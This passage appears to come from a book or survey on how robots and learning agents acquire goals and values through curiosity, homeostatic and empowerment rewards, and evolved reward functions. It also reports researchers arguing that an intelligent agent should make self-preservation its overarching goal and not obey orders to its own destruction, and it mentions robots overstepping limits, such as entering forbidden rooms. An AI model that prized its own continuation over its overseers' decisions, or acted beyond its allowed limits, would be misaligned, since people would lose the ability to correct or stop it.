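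Most of the support for the proposal comes from human and animal behaviour. In a gambling task, for example, how happy people said they felt depended strongly on recent prediction errors. Some of the other evidence is less convincing. The theory predicts that people avoid information when they are too optimistic and seek it when they are too pessimistic, so either behaviour fits it unless someone measures their optimism independently.

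Gershman's best illustration of goals that nobody needs is an experiment by Chu and Schulz. An adult told children to fetch stickers from a box at the end of a spiral marked on the floor, and all walked straight to the box. When the adult told them to play, most walked along the spiral. They were pursuing a different goal quite efficiently, although someone who assumed they only wanted stickers would have thought they were wasting effort.

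### New in content, in origin or in neither

A goal can be new in content, if nobody had already written it down, or new in origin, if the robot rather than its designer chose it. Goal-setting robots do better on content than on origin, though they vary. The millirobot's five skills all come from its engineers, so none of its goals is new. The joystick robot aimed for tennis ball paths that no one had listed, but each was a point in a space that engineers had defined object by object. RATs had the least restricted goals, since nobody had written down lifting the tissue box as a goal. But a model trained on human text generated that goal, and the robot could only use the basic movements and objects that the simulator offered.

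The origin of an agent's goals is harder to judge, because it depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Agent57, for example, is a game-playing program that chooses how to weigh curiosity against points before each round. Its creators presented this as a technique for adjusting the reward and never mentioned goals. Colas and colleagues note that Agent57 becomes autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, if one counts the selection mechanism as part of the agent. Redescribing the program this way doesn't change it, so whether an agent "sets its own goals" in this sense can't settle whether the goals are its own.

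Gershman's two levels have a similar problem. He acknowledges that one can rewrite any such agent as an ordinary learner with a single fixed reward by treating its internal state as part of its surroundings. He prefers two levels because they make learning easier and fit human psychology better. These are good reasons, but they don't show that the agent's objectives come from the agent itself.

Still, the goal depends on the robot's history as well as the designer's rule. Measuring competence progress requires a record of successes and failures, which only the robot's own attempts can supply. Two arms with the same rule but different records will choose different goals because of what each has done. This makes such a goal partly new in origin. A goal drawn at random isn't new in this way, even if no designer thought of it, because nothing in the robot's history explains it.

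The robot chooses its goals but can't change the rule it uses to choose them. Its goals are also too short-lived to be values, since under a rule based on progress, the robot drops each goal once it has mastered it. Only the preference for getting better at things lasts, and the designers wrote that. For the arm to develop a value of its own through this process, the value would have to outlast the progress that first made it attractive, such as an attachment to stacking that persists after the towers have stopped falling.

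## Rewards tied to the robot's body and its power to act

A reward for progress fades as the robot learns. A designer who wants a robot to have lasting preferences could instead reward it for something that, like satisfying hunger, is never finished, such as keeping its battery charged (a homeostatic reward) or keeping its options open (empowerment). Both give the robot something like a stake in events, because running low on power or getting stuck reduces its reward.

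### Distance from a set point

The formula for homeostatic reward used here comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They wanted to explain how an animal's bodily needs turn into rewards. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a current level h and a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

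D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D before − D after

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Keramati and Gutkin assume n > m > 1.

Suppose the stacking arm runs on a battery with a set point of 80%. If we measure gaps in steps of ten percentage points and set n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for the battery alone is the gap squared. The same charger then has very different worth at different times:

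| Battery before | Battery after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 30% | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 80% | 90% | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Adding ten points of charge produces eleven times as much reward when the battery is emptier, but the reward is negative above the set point. If n and m were equal, the first two rewards would both be 1.

A large need also reduces the reward for meeting a smaller one. If the arm's motor is three steps too hot when the battery is at 70%, the drive is √(1⁴ + 3⁴), or about 9.06. Charging to 80% lowers it only to 9, so the reward is about 0.06, instead of the 1 it would be if the motor weren't too hot. Cooling the motor would earn the arm much more. Keramati and Gutkin give the human example that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

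The discount γ determines whether the reward favors staying charged. An arm that lets its battery fall from 80% to 20% in one step and recharges to 80% in the next gets rewards of −36 and then +36. With γ = 1 these cancel, so the arm does as well as one that stayed at 80%. With γ = 0.9 the total is −36 + 0.9 × 36 = −3.6, so staying charged is better. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for any discount below 1, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes discounted deviations from the set point.

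A learner with a homeostatic reward can act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but animals injected with it daily after the same cue learned to counteract the drop. When the cue came without the injection, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. A robot could similarly learn to charge before a long job.

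The arm could also come to like things that meet no need. Keramati and Gutkin think animals estimate what food will do for them from its taste, before they digest it. This would explain the appeal of saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water piped into the stomach. If the arm judged a charger by its green light, it might start seeking out green lights. Nobody would have programmed that preference, though the arm should lose it if its estimates improve.

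A robot learning this way could still come to harm. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point and did not know which actions were bad for them. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the set point. They offer this as an explanation of how animals avoid lethal extremes without experiencing them. But a robot whose battery died 50 units from the set point might have run out of power while still learning. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has since combined this kind of reward with deep networks to model eating over longer periods.

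### Robots that can be damaged

The formula does not require a real battery. If an arm plugged into the wall had a software counter that ticked down and a button that reset it, the arm would learn to press the button just as well.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want the danger to the robot to be real. They note that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking "whose goals?" They answer that an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as living things do. They doubt that an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders until it destroys itself, because it can then no longer follow orders.

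Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes their proposal to build a robot that can sense threats to its own existence. The robot would then have to develop something like feelings to guide it away from those threats. Soft materials suit this purpose because a soft body can tear, and sensors spread through it could register the damage. In a lecture covered in HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, Damasio made a similar point about soft robotics, saying that robots need to become vulnerable to become human-like.

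The most direct test so far used a neural network without a body. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) made the network's computing machinery vulnerable to the objects it was processing, so that its processing affected its ability to keep computing. They then changed the relationship between labels and data over time, as if the word "cup" gradually came to mean a ball. The vulnerable network adapted better, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the rate of change varied.

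This is good evidence that vulnerability can help a learner, at least in a world that keeps changing. It isn't evidence that the network has feelings, and its designers still decided what would harm it.

### Counting what the robot could do

A homeostatic reward needs a list of the quantities that matter, which empowerment tries to do without. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea by asking whether you would want to own a corkscrew. Most people would want one, even with no bottle to open, because it is useful to be prepared.

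They measure preparedness by how much the robot's actions could influence what it later senses:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the robot's action, or a sequence of them, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if many outcomes are possible from state s. The second is high if the outcome remains uncertain even once we know the action, so subtracting it leaves only the variety the robot can cause. "Max" means we use the way of choosing actions that makes the result largest. Engineers call that maximum the channel capacity, the most information a sender can reliably get to a receiver. Here the robot's motors are the sender and its sensors are the receiver.

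If actions always have the same effect, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of different sensor states the robot can reach. Take a robot on a floor of square tiles that senses only its position. At each step it can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay put:

| Starting place | Tiles reachable in one step | Empowerment | Tiles reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
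| Middle of an open room | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked cupboard, one tile wide | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that seeks higher empowerment leaves the corner and avoids cupboards that might lock behind it. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, equivalent to a choice of 11 to 46 squares. They treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, so any agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid dying.

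If the floor is so slippery that the robot ends up on any of the five tiles with equal probability, whatever it does, both terms are 2.32 bits and its empowerment is 0. A screen of random noise adds no empowerment for the same reason, unless the robot can control the pixels.

Empowerment depends on what the robot can sense as well as what it can do. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated robot near a box. If the robot could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was highest close to the box. If it could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere. If the box wouldn't move, empowerment was lower around it because the box was in the robot's way. So an engineer could give the arm an interest in cups just by adding a sensor for their positions.

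This might be a strange sort of interest, though, because empowerment depends on what the robot could do, even if it never does any of it. An arm with this reward might pull all six cups within reach and leave them there. It would also have no reason to learn about its surroundings if it already had plenty of influence over them, so Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity rather than a rival.

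### The physics of staying upright

The computation needed to count outcomes grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. A real arm also moves continuously instead of from tile to tile. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and colleagues, PRX Life, 2024) gives a way to calculate empowerment for moving bodies without enumerating the options.

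They first work out the path the body would follow if the robot did nothing. Next they calculate how far a tiny push at each moment would shift the body's later state. As long as the pushes and the noise are small, the shifts are proportional to the pushes, and the channel capacity has a known formula:

E = max Σ ½ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

Each i is an independent direction in which pushes can shift the later state. ρᵢ (rho) is how sensitive the body is in that direction, and σᵢ (sigma) is how much of its fixed total effort the robot puts into it. The maximum is over all ways of dividing that effort among the directions.

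For example, a pendulum with a weak motor has less empowerment when it hangs down than when it is balanced upright. Gravity soon swings the hanging pendulum back after any push, while a slight push sends the upright one far to either side. If ρ is 1 for the hanging pendulum and 9 for the upright one, and the budget is 1, their empowerment is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats and ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A controller that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore balances the pendulum upright, as Tiomkin and colleagues showed in simulation without any reward for height.

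The result connects empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which physicists use to measure how fast small differences between two paths grow. Empowerment is high where small differences grow quickly, if the robot can cause them. Tiomkin and colleagues think this is why the behaviour resembles that of living things, which also keep themselves in positions from which they could do many things next. Their calculation fixes each sequence of pushes in advance, whereas a real robot can react along the way. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, a follow-up by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, accounts for this feedback.

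Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, went further and dropped empowerment. They object that a designer has to choose the variables it measures, which biases what the robot does. Their replacement is the rate at which small disturbances would grow if the robot didn't correct them. They tested it on four simulated bodies that started out hanging down. The scores are the average height of the tip or head near the end of a run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright:

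| Body | Shah and Tiomkin's reward | Empowerment | Intrinsic Curiosity Module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Humanoid figure anchored by its feet | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

It is impressive that a humanoid stood up with no reward for standing. But the comparison with empowerment isn't quite even, because the new reward was paired with a planner that searched many possible movements ahead, and the empowerment controller did not use that planner. Shah and Tiomkin also chose a test that suits a reward for instability, since upright is these bodies' most unstable position. In a box with nothing to balance, their agent only kept away from the walls. The method needs detailed access to the equations of motion, so for now it works only in certain simulators.

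The designer still influences what the robot does by choosing its body, the planning horizon and the penalty for effort, and by deciding to reward instability.

### Camping on a toy

A robot rewarded for empowerment can also get stuck on something trivial. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from September 2026. If the arm could set a dial to any of a hundred positions in one action, the dial would offer log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, which is more than the best square in the maze offered in five steps. The arm might turn the dial for months. Belikov compares this to people getting hooked on computer games.

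Other ways of earning the reward are just as pointless. A robot could earn it by filling a notebook with random symbols, because what it later sees on the page reveals exactly what it wrote. Two robots could also exchange nonsense. If one sends a random message and the other replies predictably, the first has complete control over what it hears next.

The score also depends on how many steps ahead the robot looks. For example, a lamp might light up after two button presses only if the buttons were different. A robot that looks one step ahead and doesn't remember its first press would find no influence at either press, though the two presses together give it 1 bit. But a robot can also look too far ahead. In a hundred steps, it could get from any square of the maze to any other, so every square would score 6.64 bits and it would have no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this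 the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has nothing left to care about.

Belikov suggests combining rewards so that each covers for another's weakness. One popular method rewards a robot for learning skills that an observer could tell apart. On a round floor, the robot can satisfy it by shuffling slightly in a different direction for each skill without ever leaving the centre. Adding a reward for novelty would draw it outwards. For a program that draws pictures, Belikov proposes four terms:

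r = α × empowerment + β × structure + γ × diversity − λ × cost

Here γ is a weight, not the discount. Empowerment alone would produce something like random noise, since the program controls every pixel. The structure term rewards pictures in which one part helps to predict another, the diversity term stops the program from drawing the same checkerboard every time, and the cost term discourages pointless changes. Belikov admits that the program could still cycle through a limited set of pictures. Combining rewards also means that the designer has to set four weights.

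Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can fully cure camping, and would change the world instead. People stop playing games eventually because they have to eat. In his proposed simulation, predators hunt prey and every action uses energy. As energy e falls from its maximum of 1, the predator's movements get weaker and less accurate:

actual movement = e × intended movement + noise of typical size −ln e

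The full version sets a minimum for the first factor and a maximum for the noise. At full energy, a movement of size 1 comes out as intended. At e = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.5, with noise of about 0.69. At e = 0.2, it shrinks to 0.2, with noise of about 1.61, and the predator can hardly control where it goes. Catching prey restores energy but brings no direct reward. A predator rewarded for empowerment should still learn to hunt, because a starving predator has little influence.

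Belikov has proposed this experiment but not reported results. He plans to record how long predators spend on toys and how low their energy gets before they start moving towards prey. A predator might chase prey only because chasing it is interesting, so he would also switch off the effect of energy on movement and replace the prey with food that stays still.

### Whose stake is it?

An engineer chose the arm's 80% set point and could as easily have chosen 20%. In animals, evolution set the corresponding numbers. Empowerment has no set point, but the engineer chooses the sensors and the number of steps, and these choices can determine whether the arm prefers cups or a dial. On this view, such rewards make a robot's preferences last longer but don't make them any more its own.

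But suppose an arm runs on a real battery and its motors weaken as the battery drains. If the engineer deletes the battery from this arm's reward, the arm will soon be unable to lift a cup, whatever it is rewarded for, while the arm with a counter in its software loses nothing when the counter is deleted from its reward. The engineer can also choose the wrong set point for the arm with the battery. If its motors start to fail below 40%, a set point of 20% is a mistake because of how the arm's body works, and no set point for the counter could be a mistake in that way. This difference seems real, and it means that things can go well or badly for a robot by a standard that nobody programmed.

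A robot doesn't own its values just because a failure can stop it, since every cordless vacuum cleaner stops when its battery is flat. The failure also has to affect what the robot learns to care about. Belikov's predators would meet that condition, but they would value food only as a means to keep their influence, much as Bostrom expects almost any agent to protect itself for the sake of its other goals. An arm with a homeostatic reward values charge for its own sake, but only because someone wrote the reward that way. Man and Damasio's robot comes closest to meeting the condition while also valuing its upkeep for its own sake, if its designers can make it care about damage that would really disable it.

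Even then, every robot of that make would have the same need, and anyone could identify it from the design, so it does not meet the minimum standard for a self-generated value. Empowerment has the same problem, but less severely, because a robot has to estimate its influence from what it has learned so far. A robot that increases its empowerment step by step may also settle at the nearest local maximum, so its starting point can affect where it ends up.

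Robots can differ much more in how they meet their needs. Suppose two identical mobile robots share two chargers, and one robot's first few visits to the left-hand charger fail because of a loose cable. It may keep using the right-hand charger long after someone has fixed the cable, because it never tries the other one again. That preference depends on the robot's history, and it can last because the robot keeps needing to recharge. It is a very minor preference to call a value, but a robot arm rewarded only for progress would have had no such reason to keep it.

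## Letting evolution or learning write the reward

Engineers chose the set point for the arm's battery and the formulas for curiosity and competence. Some researchers have tried to avoid such choices. They decide only how to score a robot's whole life, then let a computer try thousands of reward functions and keep the one whose learners score best. The winning functions sometimes reward things that the score doesn't measure.

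### Scoring whole lifetimes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a general framework for this, which they call optimal rewards. It separates the reward, which the agent learns from, from fitness, which measures how well its life went. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate reward function.
2. Pick a world at random from a set of possible worlds.
3. Put a new learner in that world and let it learn from the candidate reward for its whole lifetime.
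4. Calculate fitness from the record of that life.
5. Repeat this in many worlds and average the results.
6. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the reward with the highest average fitness.

In symbols, the optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, F is the fitness measure, and E is the average over worlds and lives. The learner receives only r, not F.

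The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself. If fitness depends only on getting food, we might reward the agent only for getting food. The optimal reward is chosen from a set that includes this one, so it can't do worse, but it could do better.

### Hungry and thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this in a simulated 6 by 6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions stay the same throughout an agent's life but differ between lives. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating stops its hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

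The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. This was the best reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Eating still earns the most reward. But the agent is hungry nearly all the time, and while it is hungry, it gets 0.04 less reward per step if it is also thirsty. So the best reward function encourages drinking, although drinking doesn't count towards fitness.

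The size of this penalty matters. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it avoids about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties, a little less than the 0.5 reward for a meal. If the penalty were 0.4, a drink would avoid 4 in penalties, as much as the reward for eight meals, and the agent might never leave the water. In the experiment, fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat often enough. Every reward that beat the best one based only on eating included some penalty for thirst.

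An agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn that it needs to drink. But its estimates of future reward would have to spread back from the food, along the route, to the water, much as the arm's estimates spread back from a finished stack to the first grasp. If the agent is also penalized for thirst, it learns sooner that drinking was a good idea.

In the bottom row of the table, the agent oddly earns twice as much for being thirsty after a meal as for not being thirsty. This needs no deep explanation, because agents are so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues leave both out of their analysis of thirst. A search like this determines only the parts of a reward that affect the score, so a reward that nobody wrote can also contain preferences that serve no purpose.

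The reward also can't specify where the water is, because the water moves from one life to the next. Each agent learns the location and stores it in its value function. The search therefore builds facts that hold in every world into the reward and leaves the agent to learn whatever is specific to its own world.

### Play and exploration

The same method can produce something that looks like play. In a second experiment, two boxes stood in corners of the grid. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time.

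The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and began eating at close to their full rate. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn all this after the food arrived.

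Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from 2010, added an experiment about exploration. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird can't see it from a distance. The candidate rewards had two parts:

r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

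The number c is how many steps ago the bird last took the same action in the same place. If that was 2 steps ago, the second part is 0.5b, and if it was 100 steps ago, 0.99b. It is a novelty reward that recovers with time. The search looked for the best a and b, and the researchers averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps:

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
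| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a model that wrongly assumed the worm's location depended only on what the bird could currently observe. It therefore kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, which kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

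Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A reward for fitness alone would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a perfect way of representing it. Real learners have short lives and poor models, so rewarding them for things that usually lead to fitness helps. They think this is also why evolution made play and exploration enjoyable for animals.

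These rewards can support lasting preferences better than shaping rewards, which engineers commonly use to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end. A shaping reward's influence disappears as the agent learns, so a shaping reward for opening boxes might have worn off before there was any food in them. An optimal reward can change which behaviour is best, so the preferences it produces needn't fade.

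### Creatures that inherit what they like

In these experiments, a program tried out rewards one by one. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let rewards evolve in 1991, in a simulated world with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each creature inherited two small neural networks. An evaluation network scored how good its current situation was, and an action network chose where to move. Only the action network changed during the creature's life.

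The reward was the change in the creature's own evaluation:

r = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

If a creature moved next to a plant and its evaluation rose from 0.4 to 0.7, it became more likely to make that move again. A creature whose evaluation network scored predators highly would learn to approach them and would probably die before reproducing. Creatures with enough energy reproduced, with occasional random changes to the genes they passed on. A creature's fitness was how well it survived and reproduced, and the program had no separate formula for it.

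Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved came far behind. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original report left out many details and included no statistical tests. They ran 4,000 populations of each kind for up to 2,000 steps:

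| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, no evolution or learning | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The three original designs rank in the same order, but adding evolution to learning gains only about 60 steps. Creatures that only learned presumably had evaluation networks that evolution had not tuned, yet they still did better than creatures with fixed networks. So in the short run, most of the benefit seems to have come from learning itself rather than from evolved preferences. Evolution may have needed more time, since the original experiments ran for millions of steps.

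Early in those longer periods, the genes that made creatures like being near food hardly varied, because creatures needed that liking to learn to approach food. Later, creatures were born already inclined to approach food. The genes for that behaviour then stayed constant, and the genes for the liking began to vary. Ackley and Littman saw this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes innate.

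They also described an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a badly adapted learning system from natural selection. A creature could then approach food all its life while its evaluation network gave food a low score. Evolution shaped the network to favour food at first, then stopped correcting it. If a robot's reward evolved in this way, it might conflict with the robot's behaviour, and neither would be a reliable guide to the other.

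In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) explain the advantage of evolving a reward over evolving behaviour directly. Evolution works from a single number for each life, such as the number of offspring, while the creature's senses provide information at every moment. An evolved reward can turn that information into a signal to learn from, and the signal needn't concern what evolution selects for. In one experiment they describe, simulated animals that learned to predict what they would sense next got better at finding food during their lives. Over the generations, their populations also did better than ones that couldn't learn, although selection depended only on how much food they ate.

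Learning has costs too. A creature performs badly until it has learned, and it may learn the wrong thing.

Evolution can also choose which events a robot finds rewarding. Earlier intrinsically motivated robots practised skills around "salient events" that engineers had specified, such as a light coming on. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot*, regarded this as a limit on the robots' autonomy. They let a simulated robot's salient events evolve instead, and used neural networks so that the method would work with noisy sensors as well as in simple grids. With this method, nobody would have to decide whether the stacking arm should treat a ringing bell or a falling cup as salient.

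### Adjusting the reward while an agent learns

Testing every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. Even in a world of 36 squares, testing each of 54,000 rewards over 200 lives of 10,000 steps requires simulating 108 billion steps. A reward that is itself a neural network could have thousands of adjustable numbers, far too many to try every combination.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng and colleagues used gradient descent instead, building on a method they had published in 2018. Gradient descent works out how a small change to each number would affect the result, then changes all of them slightly in the direction that helps. The difficulty is that the reward affects the result only indirectly, by changing what the agent learns. Their method follows both links in the chain:

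effect of the reward on the score = (effect of the policy on the score) × (effect of the reward on the policy)

Suppose one number, θ (theta), sets how strongly the arm tends to reach for cups, and another, η (eta), sets its reward for touching one. One round of learning increases θ by 0.1 × η. If the arm's task score rises by 3 for every unit of θ, raising η by 1 raises the score by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the method increases η. If cups were a distraction and the score fell by 3 for every unit of θ, the method would reduce η, perhaps until the reward for touching cups became negative.

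At the start of each simulated life, the program picks a new task and gives it to a new agent with a random policy. The agent learns from the current intrinsic reward for several rounds, and then the program adjusts the reward. A second network estimates how well the agent will do in the rest of its life, so the program can adjust the reward before that life ends. When it ends, the program discards the agent's policy but keeps the reward for the next agent.

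Zheng and colleagues found that the learned rewards captured knowledge about when to explore and when to exploit what the agent had already found. The rewards also worked for other kinds of learners and in worlds where actions had different effects. A copied policy transfers less well because its instructions for how to act stop working when the body or the world changes. With a reward, a new agent is given what to aim for and can find its own way of getting it.

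In all these designs, the reward stays fixed once the search is over. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, argues that fixed rewards limit how well agents can adapt, and tests simulated agents whose reward functions keep changing during their lives. The agents gave up a behaviour that at first earned them reward but turned out to harm them, without anyone changing the reward by hand. This is probably the closest of these designs to a robot that revises its own preferences, although Bailey still wrote the rule for revising them.

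### What the designers still chose

The experimenters did not write "avoid thirst" or "open boxes" into a reward, but their other choices had a large effect on what the search could find.

Researchers chose the fitness measure in all of these experiments except Ackley and Littman's. The penalty for thirst was surprising only because Singh and colleagues had counted meals rather than drinks. Zheng and colleagues scored each agent's lifetime by its success at tasks that people had set, so the learned intrinsic rewards were a means to an extrinsic one.

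The designers also chose the worlds. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues set the rate at which boxes closed so that an agent would usually do better by running between the two boxes than by waiting at one, and the best agents did run between them. Even in Ackley and Littman's world, where no one wrote a fitness formula, someone had to decide what food does. In the 2026 version, a plant restores up to 100 units of energy and each move uses 0.3. If plants drained energy instead, we would expect creatures to evolve a dislike of them.

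Most importantly, the designers chose which rewards the search could consider. In the boxes experiment, they let the reward depend on whether a box was open so that the search could find one that encouraged play. They let the bird's reward depend on how recently it had done something because they expected exploration to help. Without that term, the search could not have found a reward for novelty. The form of the creatures' networks also matters. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations survived about 200 steps longer, more than three times the gain from adding evolution to learning.

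Still, the search found a penalty that the designers couldn't easily have chosen themselves. They might have guessed that thirst should be unpleasant, but hardly that the best penalty was 0.04. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, think this is still good advice for people writing rewards by hand, because robots often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the goal. A large search can find the rare rewards that avoid this problem.

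*Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's journalistic book *Out of Control*, reports that Ackley tried to improve on evolution by editing his creatures' genes so that they would use a couple of resources he noticed they were overlooking. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a designer can write a preference that looks obviously good and be wrong about its effects.

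With these methods, the designer no longer writes the reward but still decides what it is for. The methods also still need a starting motivation, because a creature can't learn every way of evaluating its actions, as Batali and Grundy argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996).

### Selection with nobody choosing

Animals also have innate motivations that they didn't choose, but no designer picked a fitness measure or an environment for natural selection. Whether this makes an animal's values more its own than those of a robot with an evolved reward depends on what counts as having values of one's own.

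Under most of the standards, it makes no difference whether a designer, evolution or learning writes the reward. Luck and colleagues accept innate motivations of any origin. For Smithers, an inherited law isn't one's own, whether it came from nature or a computer search. Bailey's agents get closer to Smithers's standard because their rewards change during their lives, but the agents don't choose the rule for changing those rewards. Dworkin's and Totschnig's tests concern what a robot can do with its preferences now, so a robot could pass or fail either test with any kind of reward.

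An evolved reward doesn't meet the minimum standard for a self-generated value, because it depends on the lives of earlier agents and not on the robot's own. This is true whether or not anybody chose the fitness measure. Every robot with the thirst penalty has the same one, but robots can learn different things under it, such as a lasting preference for one of two water sources.

The bodily standard depends instead on whether selection works through survival. Ackley and Littman's creatures disappeared when they ran out of energy, and their likings disappeared with them unless they had offspring. That resembles Heylighen's account of animal values as internal stand-ins for natural selection. Singh and colleagues' agents could go hungry for their whole lives without dying. The program gave their reward a low score and tried the next one. Ackley and Littman's creatures had more at stake in this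 sense, though their bodies were only numbers in a program and didn't have to rebuild themselves as living cells do.

The absence of a chooser could matter most when we judge whether an agent's values are its own by how it acquired them. It shouldn't matter to Hakli and Mäkelä, who hold that an attitude can be compelled without anybody doing the compelling. But the case of Beth and her dean suggests that ownership is undermined when someone intended the agent to have a particular value. If so, natural selection doesn't undermine ownership, though a designer who runs a search might.

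Breeders of retrievers never wrote a gene, but they kept the dogs that liked to fetch, so the liking is as much their doing as if they had written it. An engineer could do the same by running an evolutionary search many times and keeping only the robot arms that loved stacking cups. The reward would have evolved without anyone writing "stack cups", but the engineer would still be in the position of the dean. This would not be true of an engineer who kept whichever arms lasted longest without repairs and was surprised to find them stacking cups.

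This version of the standard therefore depends on what people selected for, regardless of whether they wrote the reward or searched for it. By that test, the dislike of thirst in Singh and colleagues' agents was less intended than the liking for boxes, because the researchers designed the boxes experiment to show how a reward for play could emerge. To apply the test to a robot, an engineer would need records of both the search and the robot's own training, including any runs that people discarded because the robots liked the wrong things.

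## Choosing which values to fix and which to leave open

A designer who lets a robot find its own goals has to decide what the robot must always want, what it must never do and what it may take up for itself. *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots* (Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) deals with settings where tasks may change over time and a robot can't rely on prior knowledge. The practical reason to leave some goals open in such settings is that nobody can list the right ones in advance.

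But a robot that is free to take an interest in anything can spend months on the bell while its owner wants the cups put away. It might also search someone's bag, break fragile things or enter a forbidden room. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) give these examples in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* and propose a framework for directing a robot's learning without dictating all of it. They later retitled the work *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, where "alignment" means a match between what a machine pursues and what people want from it.

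### Purposes, desires and goals

In this framework, a purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot. A desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose (the later revision calls it a "robot purpose"). A goal is whatever would satisfy the desire in a particular place.

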